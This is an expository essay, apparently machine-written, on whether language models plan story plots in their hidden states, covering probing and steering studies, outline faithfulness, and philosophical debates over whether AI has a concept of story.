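| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 0.081 |

The length of the text alone predicts a fair amount. For Gemma, it gives about two fifths of the hidden states' improvement over the base rate. Each model apparently tends to put the same kinds of events at the same points in its stories, so part of the apparent anticipation could reflect how far along the story is.

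Predictions from hidden states beat the base rate for at least four events ahead in all four models. Four events are a large part of these stories, about 44% of the average OLMo story. The lead shrinks with distance. For Gemma, it falls from 0.282 for the next event to 0.160 for the fourth and 0.060 for the ninth.

The lead over the text-only predictors disappears much sooner. Two events ahead, it is 0.008 to 0.027 and no longer statistically significant. Four events ahead, the text-only predictors score slightly higher for every model except OLMo, though these differences aren't significant either.

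This comparison matters because a story's text already limits what can follow. If Ruth and Tom quarrel over the boat in the second paragraph, a probe that predicts a social event four events later may only be detecting the quarrel. A large lead at that distance would have suggested that the network had computed something that is hard to get from the text. Jung and colleagues found no such lead, although their probes could only find patterns that a weighted sum of the hidden state reveals.

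The hidden states' lead in predicting the next event is real but has a simple explanation. Main events are only 344 characters apart on average, or about 60 words. At the end of an event, the network has to prepare the next sentence anyway, and that sentence often leads straight into the next event. For OLMo, Qwen and Mistral, the last three sentences alone also predicted the next event better than either main text predictor. The hidden states' lead over those sentences shrinks to 0.079, 0.034 and 0.066, respectively.

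### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues then used the probe for social events to steer OLMo. They added its direction to the hidden states at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. Each condition had 100 stories. The table shows the average share of social events at the two highest strengths:

| Strength | No steering | Towards social | Away from social | Random direction |
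|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.5% | 56.6% | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 67.1% | 8.3% | 33.2% |

At strength 16, the share of social events rises by 17 points or falls by 24. The random direction also lowers the share by nearly 7 points, so part of the fall may come from any disturbance of that size. Such a disturbance can't explain the rise, because it lowers the share.

The steering had side effects. At strength 16, pushing towards social events lowered the share of internal events by 7 points and that of world events by 10. These drops weren't inevitable, since an event can have several labels. At strength 32, seven of the 100 stories had no main events, and eight contained disruptive repetition.

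Gemma had the most predictable events of the four models, but the same method gave no control over them. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering strengths of 1 to 4 had no clear effect. At strength 8, steering in either direction lowered the share of social events. Most of the stories became incoherent at that strength, and all of them did at 16 and 32.

These results don't establish that OLMo stores a plot, partly because the steering had to be so strong. Its strength is measured in standard deviations of the hidden states along the steering direction, calculated at the ends of first events. Steering by one or two standard deviations had no clear effect, and reliable control in both directions appeared only at 16. The hidden states would hardly ever get that far from their average without steering, so the model may not normally use this direction.

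The steering also continued through the whole story, so it could have worked like an instruction to write about families and friendships. That would produce more social events even if the model didn't prepare for any particular one. To show preparation, researchers would have to alter the hidden state at the end of one event and find that the model then leads up to a different next event, as in the tests of latent planning with rhymes.

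The labels are also too coarse to describe a plot. There are three, and at least one must apply, so only seven combinations are possible. A wedding and a betrayal can both be social events, and Ruth finding her boat and Ruth's house burning down can both be world events. A model could therefore fix all the labels in advance without determining what happens.

### A character predicted from the prompt

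Some of a story's content can be predicted before the model writes a word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots with 7 or 8 billion weights the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. After an opening about a car named Dependable, one model wrote about the car cruising down a highway and then introduced a chatty parrot. For each model, the researchers kept equal numbers of sentences for the four most common animals and left out sentences that named the animal in the first two words. A small network could predict the animal from the model's hidden states for the prompt, with accuracy clearly above the 25% expected from guessing.

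This is better evidence of preparation for a specific choice than the event labels provide, but the task is much smaller than planning a plot, since the animal appears a few words into a single sentence. The models also always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined the animal, and the only question was whether a simple predictor could identify it. The first sentence may also reveal the animal, since a story that starts at a pond probably features a duck or a frog. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, not with a predictor given only the prompt. They also leave open whether the information they decoded affects the writing.

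Dong and colleagues also tracked the prediction through the sentence. The probes' accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. The researchers suggest that the models first outline the answer, then focus on the next few words, and represent the target more clearly again as the context builds up. When the researchers asked the models in separate runs which animal they would choose, the answers were far less accurate than the probes. A chatbot's statement about what it will write is therefore a much less reliable guide than its hidden states.

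### Several possible continuations at once

A model could also prepare for a story's future without choosing a particular one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tested this with small transformers that had to find a path through a network of numbered points. Each problem had two correct paths from the start to the goal, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy that shared no points with either. The researchers compressed the hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the states before the answer carried about each path.

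In problems the model solved, those hidden states carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. With longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45, and the share of problems the model solved fell from 92% to 60%. The hidden states thus kept some record of a second solution, at least when the problem was easy. That record may be left over from a search for any route to the goal, and the models weren't writing stories. But if the same holds for fiction, a probe that finds information about a sad ending can't show that the model has chosen it, since the states may also hold information about a happy one.

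These path problems are also the task in which information about later tokens stayed high. With short paths, it was even higher for the second point on the route than for the first. In an artificial grammar, it dropped to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. This kind of preparation may help more with a detective story than with a string of loosely connected adventures, because a detective story's ending limits which clues will work.

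### A plan that shifts during writing

Preparation may also change while the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that a model's own text is more familiar to it than a prompt written by a person. They describe the model's expectation of a whole continuation s, given a prompt I, by Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

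If the prompt is unfamiliar, many continuations fit it about equally well, so P(I | s) barely distinguishes them and the choice depends mostly on the model's general tendencies, P(s). As the model adds its own words, the text becomes more familiar, and some continuations fit it increasingly better than others. The plan therefore shifts at first and then settles.

For a story, this would mean that the opening reflects the model's default and the events become more specific to the request as the text grows. Hidden states should contain little information about the ending in the first paragraph and more later on.

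Yan and colleagues tested the idea with numbers instead of stories. Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights wrote lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and the researchers used the hidden state at each comma to predict a number eight tokens later. The predictions explained more of the variation as the list grew, up to nearly 80% for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. But the models always chose the most likely token, and a model that writes long lists this way can easily start repeating a pattern. The later numbers would then be predictable even if the models' planning had not changed.

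In a second test, the models continued lists of 64 random numbers with a known mean. When the mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When its own 64 numbers replaced the original list, its next number averaged 9.4, as the theory predicts. The other results are less convincing. Across seven different means, using Llama's own numbers moved its next number significantly closer to the true mean in three cases and significantly further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. Yan and colleagues leave open whether free text behaves the same way.

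### Three accounts of how a plot takes shape

These findings bear on three accounts of what happens when a chatbot writes a story without an outline:

- **Fixed plot.** The model settles the main events, including the ending, at or near the start and writes towards them. Benzon's idea of a loose trajectory that is in place from the beginning is a mild version.
- **Narrowing constraints.** The model settles nothing in advance, but its hidden states keep track of what the story still allows or requires. Each event rules out some continuations and makes others more likely. Once Ruth has promised to pay Tom back, an ending in which she does so becomes more likely.
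- **Event by event.** The model prepares only for the next event. Later events fit earlier ones because attention gives the network access to the earlier text when it gets there.

The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | If a model continues one opening 100 times | Information about distant events | If a researcher alters a hidden state early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plot | Nearly all continuations end in the same way. | Hidden states reveal much more than the text does. | The ending can change, and the events before it lead up to the new one. |
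| Narrowing constraints | Endings vary, but less and less from later starting points. | It declines with distance, and much of it is visible in the text. | Some endings become likelier, even if the next event stays the same. |
| Event by event | Endings vary until shortly before the end. | Hidden states reveal only what the text already implies. | Later events change only if the next one does. |

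The models in the study by Jung and colleagues can't have fixed each story's full plot before writing the first word. Each model wrote all 500 of its stories from the same prompt, so its hidden states before the first word were the same every time. The stories differed only because the program drew different tokens at random. At most, the model could have fixed in advance what all its stories have in common, such as a hero who leaves home and returns with something useful.

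A plot could still become fixed after a sentence or two, once the random draws had produced a lighthouse or a stolen boat. Researchers could test this by continuing the same opening many times, because every continuation starts from identical hidden states. If Ruth finds her boat in 50 of 100 continuations of the first paragraph and loses it for good in the other 50, the ending can't have been settled by that point. If she finds it in 99, the ending was practically settled, but this could be because the model tends to write happy endings in general, so researchers would need openings that lead to different endings.

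*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) used a suitable design for detective stories. Its models wrote each story in 25 separate paragraphs so that the researchers could restart it from any of them. The models couldn't see their working notes from earlier paragraphs, so if a model picked a culprit in its notes, that choice could affect the rest of the story only through the text of that paragraph. Researchers could use this design to count how often the same person turns out to be guilty when the story restarts from the third, tenth and twentieth paragraphs.

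GPT-4's 100 continuations of Kafka's story are a small experiment of the same kind. It seems to have been practically certain that the model would write a helpful policeman, but not which route he would suggest. A plot may likewise be fixed in outline but open in its details, so different accounts can be right for different parts of the same story.

The narrowing-constraints account seems to be the best general description so far. It explains why event types are predictable several events ahead, why the predictions get worse with distance, and why distant events can be predicted about as well from the text as from the hidden states. But the event-by-event account explains most of this too, since a predictor can infer the quarrel's likely consequences from the quarrel itself, even if the model hasn't yet prepared for them. Only the test in the last column of the table, altering hidden states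 at a single point in the story, would clearly distinguish the two accounts, and Jung and colleagues didn't run it.

### Outlines and reasoning before the story

Jung and colleagues turned off the working notes that Qwen and Gemma can generate. A chatbot that outlines a story in such notes has a plot in advance, and anyone with access to the notes can read it. The model also doesn't have to prepare for a recovery thousands of tokens away, because the flood and the recovery may be twenty tokens apart in the outline, and attention can reach both when the model writes the story.

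*Planning Beyond Text* (2026) reports that most research on coherence in long stories relies on outlines, and identifies two weaknesses in this approach. Logical errors in early steps often carry over into later ones, and a rigid outline makes it hard to revise the story without rewriting much of what came before. *ConWriter* (2026) adds that most systems for long stories don't check whether each new scene fits the current state of the story world. For example, a system may follow its outline and have Ruth row home in chapter 9 even though she burned the oars in chapter 6.

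Zierstek and colleagues trained a model to plan a novel before writing it. They had other models summarise the training books scene by scene, then chapter by chapter, and finally as a whole. Their model learned to work in the reverse order, from a request to a plan for the whole book, then to more detailed plans, and then to the original text. In the training examples, the plans always fit the books because the plans are summaries of the books. The model's own books may not follow their plans, and the researchers list better plan-following as future work.

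A story may match its outline even if the outline didn't influence it. The same model wrote both in response to the same request, so both may follow the plot it writes by default. Suppose Ruth finds her boat in 90% of the stories a model writes without an outline. If she also finds it in the model's outlines, 90% of the stories would match even if the outlines had no influence.

Research on reasoning in general has ways to separate the two explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt P to an answer A, one through the written reasoning C and one that bypasses it. If all the influence goes through the reasoning, then the prompt provides no further information about the answer once C is known:

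I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

This standard is too strict for whole stories, because a request for a funny story should influence the jokes directly, whether or not the outline mentions them. But one could apply the standard to the main events alone.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether a model's answer depends on its draft and agrees with the draft's conclusion. Neither of these papers is about fiction, but a similar test would be easy to run on stories. A researcher would edit the outline so that Ruth never finds the boat, leave the request unchanged and let the model write. If she never finds it in 85% of stories written from the edited outline and 5% of those written from the original, the edit raised the share by 80 percentage points, and the model's default can't explain the difference.

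A result like this would show that the story follows the outline, but it would leave much of the writing unexplained. The model also wrote the outline from left to right, so we can still ask whether it had settled on the recovery when it wrote "flood". Fewer words separate the two events in an outline than in a story, which makes the question easier to study but doesn't answer it.

The outline also leaves most of the story undecided. "Ruth recovers the boat" omits who helps her, what she notices first and how long the search takes. To turn this line into a scene of 800 words, the model has to invent smaller events with their own causes and motives, and the three accounts apply again to each scene. It also has to keep track of which parts of the outline it has already covered, or it may write the same event twice.

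Finally, someone has to explain why a story departs from its plan. The model may gradually stop using the outline as the text between them grows. Or it may keep using it, while the chapters it has already written make a different event more likely. With an open-weight model, researchers could measure how much the outline still helps to predict a planned scene:

G = log P(scene | outline, earlier chapters) − log P(scene | earlier chapters)

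If G falls from chapter to chapter, the outline is losing its influence. If G stays the same but the story still drifts, the earlier chapters are causing the drift.

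## Whether a model has a concept of story

We could disagree about whether a chatbot has a concept of story even if we knew exactly how far ahead it prepares its plots, because people mean different things by "having a concept."

### Two standards for having a concept

On one view, a concept is a set of abilities. Someone has the concept of a story if they can distinguish stories from other texts, produce new ones, apply the structure to unfamiliar material and use it to draw inferences. For example, if they read that a flood carried Ruth's boat away, they should infer that she can't row it to market the next day.

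None of these abilities alone shows that a model has a concept of story. Piper and Bagga's classifier could sort narrative from other passages fairly well using only parts of speech, and Grimes's program produced simple tales from templates. The case is stronger for a system with all four abilities. The best argument for crediting such a system with the concept is that we judge people by the same standard. We say that a four-year-old knows what a story is if she makes one up about her rabbit and protests when her father stops before the rabbit gets home. We say this without examining her brain, so anyone who requires more evidence from a chatbot has to explain why.

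*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022) raises the broader question of whether neural networks understand anything. Some philosophers hold that computers only manipulate symbols according to rules, without interpreting them. The paper asks on what basis we can keep denying that networks understand, given that they form hidden representations and can learn almost any task researchers have set them.

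A stricter view also requires an understanding of causes and motives, or the ability to explain and correct one's own stories. Its best argument is that a model can write the right words without understanding them. A model may write "Ruth walked downstream because she wanted her boat back" only because clauses like this often follow a loss in its training text. In *Putting reasons back into reasoning*, Gubelmann (2026) argues that genuine reasoning requires being guided by reasons. Gubelmann thinks neural networks for language probably can't be guided this way, even in principle, and that systems combining them with symbolic logic have a better chance.

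Researchers can test part of the stricter view with stories in which the stock answer is wrong. If Ruth's boat drifts away in a fairy tale where rivers flow from the sea up into the mountains, she should look for it towards the mountains. A model that only repeats the stock answer might send her towards the sea. *AI-Driven Reconstruction of Online Health Narratives Using Agent-Action-Outcome Modeling* lists gaps that make up "narrative blindness", which researchers could also test for. They include failing to distinguish the person who acts from the person who experiences the outcome, and confusing sequence with causation.

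Someone who holds the ability view can accept all these tests, since they only add abilities to the list. The two views conflict only over a model that passes every test. A defender of the stricter view could still say that reasons don't guide the model, and no further story would settle the matter. Experiments on the network's internal workings could help a little. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, the model's answers about a character's beliefs depended on the relevant fact, which was who could see whom. Being guided by reasons presumably requires this kind of dependence, but whether it requires anything more is a philosophical question.

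### Fletcher's argument from causal reasoning

Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, thinks that computers will never meet even the first standard. In January 2021 he published what he calls a logical proof that they can't read or write literature. He explains it for general readers in *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels* (Nautilus, 2021). The argument has four steps:

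1. Literature depends on narrative, which consists of chains of cause and effect.
2. Neurons pass signals in only one direction, which allows a brain to think "A causes Z".
3. A computer's processor can only perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. These amount to equations, and "A equals Z" means the same as "Z equals A".
4. A computer therefore can't think "A causes Z". The closest it can get is an if-then rule, which expresses only a correlation.

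Fletcher concludes that no computer will ever write a short story, and that the best it can produce is "word soups" without coherent plots or comprehensible characters. He treats brains as machines and allows that some future technology other than the computer could produce narrative.

The first premise is partly a definition. *A new method for training creativity* (2022) similarly defines narrative as actions in a causal sequence. The argument's claims about the direction of neural signals and the operations of a processor are empirical. The argument is weakest in its claims about what a one-way signal or a logic circuit can *represent*, because these depend on interpretation.

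When Ruth hears barking and thinks of a dog, signals in her brain run from the sound to the idea of a dog, but she doesn't think that barking causes dogs. So the signals needn't run in the same direction as the causal relation she has in mind. Similarly, Fletcher grants that the parts of a computer processor operate in sequences of cause and effect, but denies that this lets the processor reason about causes. By the same argument, the fact that neurons cause one another to fire shouldn't be enough to show that a brain reasons about causes.

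Logic can also express statements that hold in only one direction. A computer can express "if A then Z" as (NOT A) OR Z. When A is false and Z is true, this is true, but the reverse, (NOT Z) OR A, is false. Fletcher is right that such a rule doesn't express a cause. In his example, Bob buys toothpaste and a toothbrush because he wants clean teeth, so one purchase predicts the other without causing it.

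But a computer can calculate the difference if it has a model of the causes. Suppose half of all shoppers want clean teeth. They buy each item with a probability of 80%, independently of the other item, while the remaining shoppers buy each with a probability of 10%. Among shoppers who buy toothpaste, the probability of also buying a toothbrush is

P(brush | paste) = (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.325 / 0.45 = 72%

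If the shop instead puts free toothpaste in every basket, and this doesn't change what anyone wants, the probability is

P(brush | do(paste)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%

Here "do" means that someone brings the event about instead of observing it. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work Fletcher cites in support of his argument. Fletcher says that Pearl's causal calculus works but needs human brains for some of its core functions. That is fair if he means that someone has to supply the assumption that one wish causes both purchases. But the design of logic gates doesn't settle whether a machine could learn such assumptions. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, quotes Pearl's remark that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting". Pearl's remedy is to give AI causal reasoning, which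 would make little sense if no computer could reason causally.

Fletcher's prediction has also failed. Chatbots write stories with coherent plots, and Russell and colleagues rated the causal chains in AI stories as slightly more continuous than those in human ones. So either a coherent plot doesn't require its author to reason about causes, or computers can do some causal reasoning. If the first is true, Fletcher could still be right that computers can't reason about causes, but a good plot would no longer be evidence of understanding. In the planning tests, most of o1's plans for the Western were valid, which gives some support to the second.

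Fletcher still thinks that emotion, imagination and narrative thinking give people an advantage over AI, according to *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher* in Ohio State Alumni Magazine.

### Chun and Elkins's reply

Chun and Elkins (2022), who direct a lab for AI and the humanities at Kenyon College, answered Fletcher in *Narrative*, the journal that had published his proof. Elkins (2026) recalls in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that they considered AI's literary abilities "not too far off". They had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on individual authors' works. These models reproduced distinctive styles and complex metaphors, and in theatre experiments they kept up dialogue and character development for a page or two.

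As Elkins recounts it, this case rests on the empirical claims that the models could already do these things and were improving. The forecast also assumes that the improvement would continue. None of this requires a theory of causal reasoning, so it avoids Fletcher's difficulties with neurons and logic gates. But it wouldn't persuade someone who doubts that a model with a convincing style understands its characters' motives.

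Elkins now thinks that long fiction is much harder to generate than style. She argues that a good plot needs "narrative causation", in which events are surprising when they happen but seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, although Jane Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. Elkins says transformers struggle with this because they write forwards, with no mechanism for working backwards from a desired effect, and because they can't revise the attention they gave to an early detail when its importance becomes clear. Unlike Fletcher, she also blames post-training that discourages conflict, and she doubts that the limits are permanent.

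Her first reason is too strong. Left-to-right output doesn't rule out preparation, as the chain rule and Claude's rhymes show, and a chatbot can work backwards in its notes. Her second reason is only partly right about attention. The stored results for an early word stay fixed, but the network computes new attention weights at every later position. If the second paragraph mentions that Tom carries a knife, and the last one reveals that someone cut the mooring rope, an attention head at "rope" can draw heavily on "knife", even if no head did so before.

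Elkins also cites the NoCha benchmark, in which accuracy fell from 59.8% on questions about single sentences to 41.6% on questions that required reasoning about a whole book. This shows that the models had trouble connecting distant details, but not that their architecture was the cause. StoryScope found that surprises that change the meaning of earlier scenes were only somewhat less prominent in AI stories than in human ones, which suggests that models are weak at making such connections rather than unable to make them.

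Benzon (2022), in *Can computers do narrative?*, skimmed the exchange, including a rejoinder by Fletcher, and called the debate pointless. He sided with neither camp, because we are far from understanding narrative in terms of either neurons or computation. He had reason to be wary of forecasts, since in 1976 he and David Hays proposed a program that could read a Shakespeare play, and he privately expected it within about twenty years. His impatience is understandable, but Fletcher's side did at least make a prediction that later stories could test.

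### A criticism of earlier models

In *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?* (2022), Yamshchikov and Tikhonov wrote about models from before ChatGPT. They observed that automatic storytelling needed a lot of human help, domain-specific procedures or a predefined plot structure. They considered language models conceptually close to the chains that Andrey Markov devised in 1913 to analyse poetry, and saw this as a "qualitative" weakness that scaling up could not fix.

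Most of their paper, however, criticises the research rather than the models. They found few datasets of longer narratives, and most of those were in English and had no labels for structure or quality. In a review of 23 papers on text generation, ten measured coherence and seven measured novelty, but no set of evaluation measures was both fully automatic and suitable for narrative. Researchers also had no agreed scheme for representing narratives, at least none that different annotators would apply consistently.

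Much of this has changed. Chatbots now write connected stories of several thousand words without a ready-made plot. More data and computing power probably helped a great deal, but changes in post-training may have helped too. Researchers have also built larger datasets of longer stories, such as StoryScope's. The annotators of film plots agreed closely on turning points.

Evaluation has improved less, because automatic judges still differ in how they count contradictions. Even basic terms such as "agency" have no settled meaning, so a researcher who wants to test whether a model has a concept of story must first choose which concept to test for.

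### From expectations to a theory

Liu and colleagues call what a model has learned about stories its "implicit theory of narrative". They define this as "a set of expectations about how stories are structured" and say researchers can investigate and manipulate its influence on the model. Classical narratologists first imagined a model of narrative and then compared it with individual stories. A language model instead learns from the stories themselves, so Liu and colleagues think narratologists could study it as an object that contains a theory.

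The word "implicit" is easy to justify, because people also follow rules of grammar that they can't state. But a "theory" should be more than a set of expectations, which could be just a list of word pairs such as "flood" and "away", or "searched" and "found". In a theory, the expectations depend on one another. If we learn that Ruth's boat was full of stones, we now expect it to have sunk near its mooring and Ruth to need a rope, and we no longer expect a stranger to find it ten miles downstream. A theory should also apply to stories unlike the ones it came from.

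The ablations by Liu and colleagues show that the expectations influence the model, but not that they are connected in this way. Ablating the agency features damaged event sequencing. This could mean that expectations about events depend on expectations about characters, but it could also come from the way the texts were rated. The researchers also found components that become *less* active as narrativity rises, which they left for later work. They found a set of learned expectations, but the idea that these fit together as a theory is still a hypothesis.

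To test the hypothesis, a researcher could alter a model's hidden states so that they represent the boat as sunk, without changing the text. If the model then became more likely to mention the rope and less likely to mention the distant stranger, its expectations would be connected. If only the word "sunk" became more likely, they would be closer to a list of separate predictions.

Liu and colleagues also warn against circular reasoning. If researchers assume that story tasks test a model's ability to make sense of the world, they can't use success on those tasks to prove that narrative helps with sense-making. The ability view has a similar problem. If having a concept of story just means being good at story tasks, the concept can't explain why a model is good at them. To explain that, researchers would have to find something inside the model that several of the abilities share.

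### Skill without rules, and rules without skill

A person can know what a story is without being able to define it. Someone's grandmother might tell excellent stories but be unable to state a single rule of plot. If having the concept of a story required stating rules, she wouldn't have it, and neither would most people who have ever told a story.

She can probably still explain particular mistakes. If her grandson retells the story and has Ruth row across the river right after the flood, she will object that the boat is gone. Her objection gives a reason without stating a general rule, and a sensible version of the stricter view would require no more. But skill at telling stories is evidence of a concept only if it extends to new material. If the grandmother had learned forty stories by heart, she could perform them just as well, yet be at a loss when her grandson asked for one about a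 tram driver.

A system can recite the rules of storytelling without being able to use them. It could say that every action needs a motive and that facts persist until something changes them, then write a story in which Ruth burns her oars and rows home with them. OpenAI's o1 came close to this when some of its Aladdin plans broke the rule about motives that its prompt had stated.

A system may have the concept of story and still break one of its rules. A novelist who knows that burnt oars are useless may forget on page 300 that Ruth burned them. To distinguish such a lapse from a rule that has no effect, a researcher could give the system a list of the current facts before each new scene. If the errors disappear, the system could apply the rule but had lost track of the facts. GPT-4o's planning improved similarly when it received a report on the story world after every action. If Ruth still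 rows with the burnt oars when they are on the list, the rule has little influence on the writing.

The researcher could also show the system its own story and ask it to correct any mistakes, without telling it where they are. A good correction would change everything that depends on the oars. If Ruth has to walk home, for example, she arrives later and leaves the boat behind. A system that fixes only the sentence about rowing may still have her tie up the boat at her mooring in the next paragraph.

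Several of the models that De Langis and colleagues tested had the opposite problem to the reciting system. They assigned Mary's cheeseburger a low probability but barely lowered their ratings of such stories, like a storyteller who would rarely have Ruth row a missing boat but wouldn't object if her grandson told the story that way.
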